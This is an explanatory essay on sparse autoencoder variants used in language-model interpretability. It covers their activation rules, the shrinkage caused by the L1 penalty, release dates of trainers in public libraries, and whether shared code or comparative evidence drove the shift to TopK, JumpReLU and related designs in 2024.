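# How shared code influenced the choice of sparse autoencoder methods in interpretability research

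## Sparse autoencoders, their variants and the libraries that train them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside trained networks. SAEs became popular after *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

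Their SAE combined a simple activation function, ReLU, with an L1 penalty in the training loss, and this became the prevailing design. In 2024 other researchers proposed four replacements: Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers now use the L1 design mainly as a baseline.

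Public libraries added code for training the new designs over much the same period, so it is unclear whether researchers adopted these designs because of the evidence or because their library offered them. Few people tried older algorithms for the same task, which may have been because they performed worse or because they lacked convenient code.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers turns a token into a vector of numbers, the activation vector. Single entries of that vector are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents far more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few of those directions on any one input. If that is right, researchers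 should interpret the directions instead of the entries, and they have to find those directions from the activations alone.

An SAE attempts this in two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer vector f, and a decoder rebuilds x from f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry fᵢ of f is a latent and corresponds to the i-th column of W_dec, which is a direction dᵢ in the space of activations. The reconstruction is b_dec plus the sum of these directions weighted by the latents, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. The columns together form the dictionary. The activation function σ sets most latents to zero, and its inputs are called pre-activations. Variants of the SAE differ in their activation function or their training loss.

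The dictionary is usually much larger than the vector it describes. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the 768-entry activation vectors of the language model GPT-2 small.

There are so many directions to choose from that countless combinations reconstruct the same vector equally well, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that an SAE trained only to reconstruct could do so without separating out any meaningful features. Researchers therefore narrow the choice by looking for a sparse combination, in which few latents are active. The superposition hypothesis leads them to expect sparsity, and it also gives a person fewer latents to inspect. They measure it by L0, the average number of latents active on an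 input.

Reconstruction error and L0 are only proxy metrics for the quality of an SAE's features, which nobody can measure directly. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent per input, by covering the space densely with directions, and would reveal no structure. Most rankings of variants nonetheless rest on a reconstruction-sparsity comparison, a plot of error (or of lost model performance) against L0.

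### Shrinkage

Training an SAE to have a low L0 runs into a technical problem. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss, and a small change in the weights almost never changes the count of active latents. The slope is zero nearly everywhere. Bricken and colleagues therefore penalized the sum of the latents, which does have a slope:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

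The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. They also fixed every decoder column at length one. Without that constraint, training could halve all the latents and double all the columns, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

The L1 penalty has a side effect that one latent is enough to show. Suppose the input lies exactly along one dictionary direction, with size x, and a single latent f has to rebuild it. Training then minimizes

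(x − f)² + λf

over values of f that are zero or more. The derivative is −2(x − f) + λ, and setting it to zero gives f = x − λ/2. With x = 1.0 and λ = 0.4 the best value is 0.8, even though f = 1.0 would rebuild the input perfectly. The perfect answer costs 0.4 in penalty. The answer 0.8 costs 0.04 in error and 0.32 in penalty, or 0.36 in all, so training prefers it.

This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. In the one-latent case, it subtracts 0.2 from every active value, so weak activations lose proportionally more: 3.0 becomes 2.8, 0.3 becomes 0.1, and anything at or below 0.2 becomes zero. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) attribute shrinkage to the encoder both detecting which latents should be active and estimating how strongly they are active. The penalty is needed for detection but only adds bias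 to the estimates.

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in trained SAEs by keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searching for better values for the active ones. In ReLU SAEs the better values were higher on average, as shrinkage predicts, while in TopK SAEs they were not. But the corrected values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction between the two variants. Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise found that rescaling the shrunken activations does not fully fix the problem, since training under an L1 penalty can also leave the encoder and decoder with worse directions. So rescaling the activations of an old SAE could not provide the full benefit of the newer variants.

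### How each variant decides which latents fire

**ReLU** sets latent i to its pre-activation aᵢ if aᵢ is positive and to zero otherwise. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use a toy model to explain why a cut-off at zero causes problems. When a concept is absent from the input, its latent's pre-activation tends to be low but is sometimes positive, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Training can push them below zero by lowering the encoder's offset, but this also lowers every genuine activation, an effect called shrinkage.

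A **Gated** SAE computes a gate gᵢ and a magnitude mᵢ for each latent. The latent equals ReLU(mᵢ) if gᵢ is positive and zero otherwise, so the gate selects which latents are active without setting their size. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. To avoid doubling the encoder's size, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same encoder direction for the gate and the magnitude and let only the scale and offset differ, which adds two parameters per latent.

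**TopK** keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the others to zero. Choosing k sets L0 directly, so no sparsity penalty is necessary. In 2024, Gao and colleagues adopted the idea from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. Its weakness is that every input gets the same number of latents, however much content it has.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed that rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. **BatchTopK** keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n inputs, so the number of active latents can vary by input and equals k only on average. In one trained SAE that they examined, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80.

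**JumpReLU** gives each latent a learned threshold θᵢ. The latent equals aᵢ if aᵢ exceeds θᵢ, and zero otherwise. Raising the threshold removes false positives without changing the activations still above it. A **Matryoshka** SAE, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), consists of several nested SAEs of increasing size trained together, so the smallest set of latents has to reconstruct the input without the others.

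An example SAE with four latents illustrates the differences. Its pre-activations are [3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.1] for the first input and [0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1] for the second.

| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, every threshold 0.5 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
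| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.0, 0.3, 1.0, 0.05 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.1 | 0, 0.4, 0, 0.1 |

TopK discards a 1.5 in the first input and keeps a 0.4 in the second. BatchTopK spends its four places on the four largest numbers, three in the first input and one in the second. What JumpReLU does depends entirely on the thresholds. With the uneven set in the last row it drops the 0.9 and keeps the 0.1 beside it, which no rule based on rank could do. (In practice the pre-activations would differ too, because each variant learns its own weights.)

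In BatchTopK, the activations kept for an input depend on the other inputs in its batch. If the second input had shared a batch with a copy of itself, each copy would have kept both 0.9 and 0.4. Bussmann and colleagues therefore use the batch rule only in training. Afterwards, they average the smallest activation kept in each of a number of batches and use the result as one threshold for all latents. This makes the BatchTopK SAE a JumpReLU SAE with a shared threshold. A Gated SAE whose two paths share their directions is also mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE.

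Trained SAEs of three different variants can thus run on the same few lines of code, and they differ in how they were trained. The important code for understanding how sharing affected the field is therefore the trainer, the library code that trains one variant, and not the code that loads finished weights.

### The public libraries

SAELens is a library for training, loading and analysing SAEs, maintained by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. With a single call, a user can load an SAE from Gemma Scope, a large set that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. The library's guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, documents trainers for all six variants described above and for matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one after another.

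Marks, Karvonen and Mueller describe their library, dictionary_learning, in *Dictionary learning via sparse autoencoders on neural network activations*. It trains SAEs on a network's activations, which it reads and edits through a separate package called nnsight. The library suits people who want to try new variants, because a new trainer fits in a single file. The researchers have also released some of the dictionaries they trained with it.

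The research group EleutherAI maintains sparsify, formerly called sae. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes a library with few options, built around the TopK recipe of Gao and colleagues. (A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a component's output from its input.) Sparsify computes activations during training instead of storing them on disk. This lets it handle very large models and datasets, but slows experiments that try many settings on the same data.

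OpenAI's release accompanied the TopK paper and has a narrower purpose. It contains the paper's code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a viewer for browsing the features of those SAEs and of a 16-million-latent SAE that the company trained on GPT-4.

Overcomplete is a library for researchers who study vision models, developed with support from the Kempner Institute at Harvard. Its package page, *Toolbox for experimenting with (Overcomplete) Dictionary Learning for Vision model*, lists ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs alongside three forms of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). NMF is a much older family of methods that approximates a table of data as the product of two smaller tables. The developers refer people who work on language models to sparsify, OpenAI's code and SAELens.

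### Four explanations and what each predicts

The shift of 2024 could have come from available trainers, comparative evidence, ease of tuning, weights that large laboratories released, or some combination of these. For example, a trainer might be necessary for a variant to spread but not sufficient.

If the availability of trainers determined which variants researchers used, a variant's use should rise when a popular library adds a trainer for it, regardless of when its paper came out. Researchers should mostly train what their own library supports, so users of sparsify should produce TopK SAEs while users of other libraries use several variants. A variant with excellent results but no trainer should stay rare. This account is somewhat plausible because writing and debugging a trainer may well take a researcher longer than running it. The SAELens maintainers estimate that training a decent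 SAE for a real language model takes a matter of hours on one A100, a common data-centre chip.

If comparative evidence drove the choice of method instead, researchers would adopt whichever variant won the published reconstruction-sparsity comparisons and would write their own trainer where none existed. Libraries would add trainers later, in response. Researchers would also change their minds when a better test overturned a ranking. This last prediction is the hardest to meet because the early comparisons relied on proxy metrics, and Barez and colleagues caution that gains on those metrics do not reliably lead to better performance on downstream tasks. A field led by evidence should have reacted once that became known.

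Tuning matters because some variants need more of it than others. In Barez and colleagues' table, a TopK or BatchTopK SAE needs a value of k, and an L1 or Gated SAE needs a value of λ. A JumpReLU SAE needs λ, a starting value for the thresholds and a bandwidth, which is the width of the window around each threshold within which training can adjust it. A user who wants 32 active latents can set k to 32, but a JumpReLU user has to find the λ that produces 32, and that value changes from model to model. To match L0 values of 16, 32 and 64 with JumpReLU SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues used penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on the larger Gemma 2 2B.

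If the need to tune λ influenced which methods people chose, TopK and BatchTopK should be most popular among small teams, even where the comparisons show no clear winner. This need should matter much less to laboratories with enough compute to train an SAE at many values of λ.

Released weights also influence which variant researchers use, because many researchers never train an SAE. They download one for the model they study and use whichever variant its makers chose. Gemma Scope contains JumpReLU SAEs, and Llama Scope, a similar set for Llama 3.1 8B, contains TopK SAEs. For models above 10 billion parameters, Barez and colleagues name Gemma Scope and its successor, Gemma Scope 2, as the main open resources, and both use JumpReLU. If this explanation is right, papers on Gemma should use JumpReLU and papers on Llama should use TopK, regardless of which variant the researchers prefer. JumpReLU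 could then become one of the most studied variants even though few people outside the large laboratories had trained one.

These accounts are hard to tell apart because their causes tended to occur together. Gao and colleagues published code along with their TopK results, and Bussmann and colleagues did the same for BatchTopK, so anyone persuaded by either paper had training code immediately. The papers on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs provide pseudocode in their appendices, which leaves readers more to implement. Comparing how quickly the two pairs spread wouldn't isolate the effect of shared code, because TopK and BatchTopK are also the easiest of the four to tune, and a faster spread would fit either explanation.

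Cases where only one of the possible causes is present are more useful. A method that had good public training code but did not spread shows that such code is not enough. Matching pursuit in SAELens and NMF in Overcomplete may be examples, if their code came out early enough for people to have used it. If researchers ignored a method that experts recommended but no library supported, that would suggest that training code is necessary. The evidence would be much stronger if use picked up soon after somebody wrote that code.

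Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well, so comparing their use can help show whether researchers choose a variant for ease of tuning or for evidence of better performance. If researchers who have trainers for both clearly prefer BatchTopK, that would suggest they choose it for convenience. To isolate the effect of released weights, one can count papers based on the researchers' own SAEs separately from papers based on downloaded ones, because only researchers who trained their own chose a variant independently of the model they wanted to study.

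A library may also lack a trainer for a method because its developers concluded from the evidence that another method was better. EleutherAI deliberately leaves the L1 penalty out of sparsify because its developers believe that TopK improves both reconstruction and sparsity. That judgement explains both why sparsify has no L1 trainer and why few people train L1 SAEs with it, so a correlation between available trainers and use doesn't by itself show that missing code caused a method to be neglected.

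According to Stanford AI Lab, Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons in 2023 for choosing an SAE over established dictionary learning methods. An SAE scales readily to very large datasets, and the older iterative methods might be "too strong", recovering features from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. Neither reason concerns the availability of code, but both can be tested. If later experiments showed that the older methods scale well and find features the model does use, missing code would be one possible explanation for their continued neglect.

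## When each method was published and when public code could train it

Public trainers can explain the shift of 2024 only if they existed before researchers took up the new variants. The dates of papers and releases provide a first check. Some projects recorded the day they added a trainer. For the others, the table gives a later date by which the trainer must have existed, marked "by".

| Variant | Publication | Authors' own training code | SAELens | dictionary_learning | EleutherAI's library |
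|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 25 April 2024 | Pseudocode only | Trainer date unknown; could run Gated SAEs by 23 October 2024 | By 12 February 2025 | None in January 2025 |
| TopK | 6 June 2024 | By early July 2024 | 19 November 2024 | By 12 February 2025 | By 21 January 2025 |
| JumpReLU | 19 July 2024 | Pseudocode only | 3 November 2024 | By 12 February 2025 | None in January 2025 |
| BatchTopK | Forum post July 2024, paper December 2024 | July 2024 | By 8 September 2025 | By 12 February 2025 | None in January 2025 |

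The dates for Gated and JumpReLU are when they were announced in posts listed in *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong. BatchTopK also began as a forum post, within about a day of the JumpReLU announcement. Bussmann and colleagues then presented it as a paper at a workshop at the NeurIPS 2024 conference.

The SAELens dates come from two records. piwheels' *sae-lens*, a page on a site that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, lists the date of every release up to July 2025. Safety's *Sae-lens*, a security company's copy of the project's release notes, shows what each version added. The maintainers number releases with an automatic tool and published four versions on 22 October 2024 alone, so a release date is probably close to the day they accepted the change.

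### Loading weights and training them

SAELens could run TopK and JumpReLU SAEs months before it supported training them. Version 3.13.1, released on 31 July 2024, added OpenAI's TopK SAEs to the weights users could load, and version 3.14.0 added the Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAEs on 5 August. Version 4.1.0 added JumpReLU training on 3 November, and version 4.4.0 added TopK training on 19 November.

| Variant | Publication to loading | Loading to training | Publication to training |
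|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 55 days | 111 days | 166 days |
| JumpReLU | 17 days | 90 days | 107 days |

For each variant, there were at least three months when SAELens users could study other people's SAEs but had no supported way to train new ones.

Training a sparse autoencoder takes more code than loading one because the training code must also compute how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, which is harder with the newer rules.

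A JumpReLU threshold raises the same problem as the count of active latents, because its slope is zero nearly everywhere. The trainer therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope inside a window around the threshold. Training requires code that is almost entirely unnecessary for someone who only wants to load Gemma Scope. According to the version 4.1.0 notes, as copied by Safety, the contributor added JumpReLU to the training class, adjusted the hand-written gradient of the step function, made the window's width configurable, changed the threshold to match the paper, and wrote tests for saving and reloading the result.

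Gated SAEs have a similar difficulty at the gate. Because the gate is either open or closed, the reconstruction error passes no slope back to it. Only the sparsity penalty would reach it, and the cheapest response to a sparsity penalty is to close every gate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues discussed the remedy with readers under their announcement. They train the gate on a second reconstruction of the input, made from the gate values alone:

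loss = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ(ReLU(g₁) + ReLU(g₂) + …) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(g))‖²

Here f is the vector of latents, g is the vector of gate values before the on-off decision, and x̂_frozen is a copy of the decoder that the last term cannot change. The last two terms are nearly the loss of an ordinary L1 SAE, which already detects reasonably well which latents should be on. The loss is needed only for training, so code that only loads a trained Gated SAE can leave it out.

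Readers who wanted to write that trainer in April 2024 needed the SAE widths and learning rates as well as the loss, but the first version of the paper omitted the widths and some of the learning rates. The team supplied them in the comments (a learning rate of 0.0003, and 131,072 latents for most of the Gated SAEs) and promised a revision within days. The omission was a small obstacle for experienced researchers, but working code would have included the same numbers from the start.

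TopK is much simpler. On a personal website, Stevens implements the rule in about ten lines of PyTorch, a standard neural network toolkit, and calls the gradients trivial. Only the selected latents receive a gradient. The BatchTopK version is a little longer because it also keeps a running estimate of the threshold for use after training.

The rest of the TopK recipe takes more code. A dead latent, one that never ranks among the top k, gets no gradient, so it cannot improve and may stay inactive permanently. Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss to revive these latents. A group of dead latents, usually 512, has to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, and the error in that reconstruction is added to the training loss with a weight of about 1/32.

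SAELens must have contained the TopK rule by 31 July, or it could not have run OpenAI's SAEs. If its training settings accepted that rule in place of ReLU, a user could have trained a basic TopK SAE that summer, without the auxiliary loss and probably with many dead latents. The release notes for 3.13.1 and 4.4.0 don't settle whether this was possible. The 4.4.0 notes list TopK training as a new feature with its own documentation and tests, so 19 November seems a fair date for the first supported trainer.

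The other two SAELens dates are even less precise. Version 4.0.7, released on 23 October 2024, added tests of Gated SAEs, so the library could run them by then, 181 days after the paper, and may have been able to train them well before. For BatchTopK, the release page, Decode Research's *SAELens* (2025), lists a fix in version 6.11.1, released on 8 September 2025, that lets users set k to a fraction. The fix implies that a trainer already existed, which could be days or months older, so the lag was at most about fourteen months.

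Going by the release dates on piwheels, SAELens put out 41 versions between the announcement of JumpReLU and the version that could train it, so a slow release cycle does not explain the wait. Two of the earliest, 3.13.1 and 3.14.0, largely added a new tutorial and made more pretrained SAEs loadable. The maintainers seem to have prioritised people who analyse SAEs over people who train new kinds, which would be sensible if most of their users were analysing SAEs.

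SAELens added JumpReLU training 16 days before TopK training, which is also odd because TopK was six weeks older and easier to implement. The dates fit two explanations. Perhaps Gemma Scope had created more demand for JumpReLU, or perhaps people who wanted TopK already had code from elsewhere and felt no need to add it to SAELens.

### Public code outside SAELens

OpenAI had public code for training TopK SAEs by early July 2024, within about a month of the paper and at least four months before the SAELens trainer. A copy of the repository's README (its introductory page) stored at that time already points to a training file. Sometime that year, Ryu (2024) published a small script in *Minimal SAE Trainer* that trains an L1 SAE by default and a TopK SAE if the user changes one option.

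EleutherAI's code is harder to date. According to the repository record for EleutherAI's *sparsify* (2024), the group created its repository on 24 May 2024, 13 days before the TopK paper was published. The README in that record, last updated on 21 January 2025, describes a library that roughly follows the OpenAI recipe. EleutherAI presumably added that part after the recipe was published on 6 June, but the first version of the library could have used the TopK rule itself, which dates back to 2013. It is certain only that the library included the trainer by January 2025.

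The dates for dictionary_learning are also incomplete. The project had its first packaged release on 12 February 2025, and the release notes, *dictionary_learning* (2025), list many changes without dates. The notes mention Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, so the library had all four variants by that day. This was 293 days after the Gated paper, 251 after the TopK paper and 208 after the JumpReLU paper. These are maximum lags, and the true ones may be far shorter.

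In an older README, Marks and Mueller list trainers for L1, Gated and TopK SAEs, and for two variants that gradually change the form of the sparsity penalty during training. JumpReLU SAEs could only be imported from SAELens at that point, so the Gated and TopK trainers came before the JumpReLU one. The README probably dates from August 2024 or later, because SAELens began to offer the Gemma Scope SAEs that month. dictionary_learning could quite likely train TopK SAEs before SAELens could, but the README doesn't confirm this, since its contents would also fit a later date, such as December.

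The library had eight tested implementations by the time Karvonen recommended it to other researchers in *Adam Karvonen's Shortform*. Karvonen put the cost of training six SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on Gemma 2 2B at roughly $1.20, or six hours on a consumer graphics card. That cost would not have stopped many people from trying a new variant at small scale.

Getting a trainer to work properly was harder, even for the maintainers. Before the February release, they corrected JumpReLU training twice, repaired the auxiliary loss for TopK, and replaced a wrong reconstruction loss in the trainer for the old L1 design. The SAELens maintainers also made repairs on 12 November 2024, nine days after releasing JumpReLU training, when they fixed how JumpReLU SAEs encoded their inputs and how the library saved and loaded them.

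So a variant could be available for some time before the code trained it properly. A researcher who tried JumpReLU in that period and got poor results could easily have blamed the method. This weakens any simple link between the date of a trainer and a rise in use, because the useful date may be that of a bug fix. (For JumpReLU the training recipe itself also changed later.)

### The order of events

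The laboratories that invented three of the variants used them before public trainers supported them. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues published their paper on Gated SAEs, the Google DeepMind team already preferred them to other kinds. In its announcement, the team said it hoped the community would adopt them too, but it did not link to any code. In a comment below the announcement, an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company was working on related ideas about shrinkage.

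OpenAI chose TopK based on its own tests. One of the researchers later explained that Gao and colleagues had run very extensive small-scale experiments before their large training run, and that TopK consistently beat the alternatives they tried. Google DeepMind's *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs* (2024) came out 43 days after the TopK paper and presented JumpReLU as narrowly better than both TopK and Gated SAEs. Less than three months earlier, DeepMind had preferred a different new variant. No library discussed here is known to have had a JumpReLU trainer when the JumpReLU paper came out.

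This is evidence that shared code does not explain where the variants came from. It is weaker evidence about why other people adopted them, since few research groups have engineering teams like those at OpenAI or DeepMind.

A team in a mentoring programme for new researchers developed BatchTopK under Neel Nanda of DeepMind. By about 20 July 2024 they had trained both TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on a billion tokens of GPT-2 small activations, using the same auxiliary loss as OpenAI, and they shared their training code with the forum post. They had reproduced TopK and improved on it within six or seven weeks of OpenAI's TopK paper, four months before SAELens had a supported trainer. They thanked Joseph Bloom, one of the SAELens maintainers, for comments on the experiments.

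This case contradicts a strict version of the code explanation, in which researchers can only use what their usual library supports, but it is consistent with a looser version. OpenAI's script was public by early July, and a small team could have worked from it without any library. The three researchers were also unusually well connected, with a mentor who had co-written the Gated paper. A graduate student without such contacts may well have waited for a packaged trainer.

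The delay between when users could load SAEs and when they could train them offers a better test, at least for JumpReLU. From 5 August to 3 November 2024, SAELens users could load JumpReLU SAEs but had no supported way to train them, and DeepMind had published no trainer. Most outside work on JumpReLU in those three months must therefore have used downloaded weights or home-made code. If JumpReLU was already common in papers from that period, the released weights are the more likely reason. A rise that began only in the winter, among people training their own SAEs, would suggest that the trainer was responsible. TopK doesn't allow as clean a comparison because OpenAI released the weights and training code together.

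The test depends on which code people used, and package downloads are a poor measure of that. Marks and Mueller told users to copy the whole dictionary_learning repository into their own project, and before February 2025 there was no package to download. The project *sae for vlm*, which trains SAEs on models that process images, contains such a copy, including trainers for all four variants. The owner of another public copy added features to it. A researcher could have added a JumpReLU trainer to a copy like this, or to a private script, months before any official release.

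The dates also don't show which way the influence ran. SAELens users may have turned to TopK in November 2024 because the library had just made it easy. The maintainers may equally have accepted the TopK trainer because their users were already training TopK SAEs with other people's scripts and wanted to stop using them.

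## What the papers that introduced the variants had shown

Someone choosing an SAE variant at the end of 2024 could consult four papers that each compared a new design with older ones. Together, the papers gave strong evidence that the new variants reconstruct activations better than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty at the same L0. They gave much weaker evidence that any one new variant was better than the others, and little evidence that the new variants learn better features.

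In all four papers, the team that introduced the variant also trained the SAEs it was compared with. The results therefore depend partly on how much effort each team put into tuning other people's designs.

### The evidence against the L1 penalty

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the Gated paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, compared Gated and L1 SAEs on three language models: the single-layer GELU-1L, the mid-sized Pythia-2.8B, and Gemma-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. The team trained SAEs at 28 places in these models. One was in GELU-1L, and the rest were in several layers of the two larger models, at three sites per layer: the outputs of the attention component and the MLP (a layer's other main component), and the residual stream, the running total to which both components add their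 results. At each place, they trained SAEs with several values of λ, which gave a curve of fidelity against L0 for each variant.

Each training step takes 50% more compute for a Gated SAE than for an L1 SAE of the same size, because the second reconstruction in its loss requires running the decoder twice. To compensate, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents, usually 196,608 against 131,072. (An appendix swaps the two widths, but the paper's main figure matches what they told readers under their announcement.) The difference in training time is often smaller than 50%, because much of the time is spent running the language model or reading stored activations from disk.

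The Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better than the L1 SAEs despite having fewer latents. At many sites they needed about half as many active latents to reach the same fidelity. The paper's main text reports an improvement at every site, but an appendix mentions one exception in Gemma-7B.

The team measured fidelity by "loss recovered". They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They then compared this damage with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros:

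loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

L stands for the model's prediction loss in each condition. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

High scores on this scale can be misleading. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, the original loss is 2.54, and setting the residual stream to zero raises it to 19.59. An SAE that recovers 99% of that difference still adds 0.17 to the loss, more than the 0.15 added by deleting the layer's entire MLP output. In comments on the announcement, an OpenAI researcher guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, and Neel Nanda, one of the paper's co-authors, agreed that the measure was poor. This problem doesn't affect the ranking of two SAEs at the same site, because both are scored on the same scale.

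The tuning was fairly light. The team searched for the best learning rate for L1 SAEs only on GELU-1L, then used the result, 0.0003, for Gated SAEs on all three models. For L1 SAEs on the two larger models, they rescaled the reconstruction error and used learning rates of 0.001 or 0.00075. They saw no noticeable difference between those two rates and didn't tune further. A better-tuned L1 SAE might have closed some of the gap. But the team didn't obviously favour its own design, since the Gated SAEs used a learning rate chosen for L1 SAEs.

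The four papers describe no repeat runs with different random seeds, so a reader can't tell how much two runs of the same variant would differ. This matters little for the comparison between Gated and L1 SAEs, because a result that holds at nearly all of 28 places and at several values of λ is unlikely to be due to chance differences in the starting weights.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested which parts of their design were responsible for its performance. Results got worse when they let the second reconstruction, which suffers from shrinkage, change the decoder. Giving the gate and the magnitude separate encoder directions didn't help, although it increased the number of parameters by 50%. Both results support the idea that the L1 penalty should influence as little of the SAE as possible, which motivated the design.

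OpenAI then reached the same verdict on the L1 penalty with a different language model and more tuning. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues compared TopK with L1 and Gated SAEs and with ProLU, a relative of JumpReLU that Glen Taggart had proposed earlier in 2024. ProLU also learns a threshold for each latent but uses a different artificial slope to train it. The team tried a grid of settings for each competitor:

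| Variant | Learning rates | Penalty weights | Passes over 6.4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Gated | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| ProLU | 3 | 6 | 6 |

For the L1 SAEs, they also tried two schedules for resampling, which gives dead latents new starting weights during training. For ProLU, they tried two versions of the artificial slope, one of which produced only SAEs with an L0 below 25.

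With 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs had a lower reconstruction error than L1 and ProLU SAEs at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated SAEs. At a fixed L0 of 128, their advantage over L1 SAEs grew with the number of latents. The other variants can't be set to an exact L0, so the team estimated their error at 128 from neighbouring runs. Dead latents don't explain TopK's advantage, because the other SAEs had about as few, or fewer.

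OpenAI's tests provide the best evidence against the L1 penalty in any of the four papers. Gated SAEs clearly beat the L1 design in those tests, even though OpenAI had nothing to gain from that result. OpenAI was the second laboratory to find this, using different code and language models from the first, and it had made a serious effort to tune the L1 SAEs.

Researchers with an old L1 trainer may have been able to gain part of the benefit of the newer variants without switching, by adding a few lines of code after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it plausible that some of the gap between L1 SAEs and the newer variants would close if users removed the many weak activations that L1 SAEs produce. Gao and colleagues found some support for this. Training an L1 SAE with a low penalty and then applying a TopK rule or a fixed threshold was sometimes better than training with a higher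 penalty.

### What the scaling runs added

OpenAI also showed that its recipe works at a size few others could attempt, by training a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Dead latents were the main obstacle. Without precautions, up to 90% of latents died in the team's tests. Anthropic had trained a 34-million-latent SAE with an L1 penalty, and only 12 million of its latents were still alive at the end.

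Gao and colleagues used two remedies for dead latents, which they defined as latents that had not fired for about 10 million tokens. They initialized each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and they added the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, which increases training compute by only about 10%. In the 16-million-latent SAE, 7% of latents were dead at the end of training.

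The team then fitted a formula to the error of its GPT-4 SAEs, with n latents of which k are active:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activation. For k = 32, the formula predicts an error of about 0.42 with 131,072 latents and 0.30 with 16 million. The second term doesn't depend on n and comes to about 0.20, so the formula implies that no number of extra latents would push the error below that level. (These are predictions for fully trained SAEs, and OpenAI lacked the compute to train the largest one to that point.)

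Loss recovered can also overstate an SAE's quality. The largest SAE scored 98.2%, but inserting its reconstructions into GPT-4 made the model's predictions only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

These runs gave researchers good reason to trust the TopK recipe for a very large SAE. They are weaker evidence on whether TopK is better than the other variants at that size, because the team didn't train a Gated or L1 SAE with 16 million latents. The team did compare the variants on GPT-4 in smaller runs. The results agreed with those on GPT-2 small, but the team was less confident in the GPT-4 results.

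### How the new variants compared with each other

| Comparison | Introduced by the paper | Language model | Result at equal L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK and Gated | TopK | GPT-2 small | Similar reconstruction error; TopK harms the model's predictions less |
| JumpReLU and Gated | JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU better |
| JumpReLU and TopK | JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU equal or slightly better |
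| BatchTopK and TopK | BatchTopK | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK better |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | BatchTopK | GPT-2 small | BatchTopK better |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK has lower error; JumpReLU usually harms predictions less |

Each variant performed best, or tied for best, in the paper that introduced it. The methods may have kept improving, but this pattern would also be likely if the variants were about equally good and each team knew its own design best.

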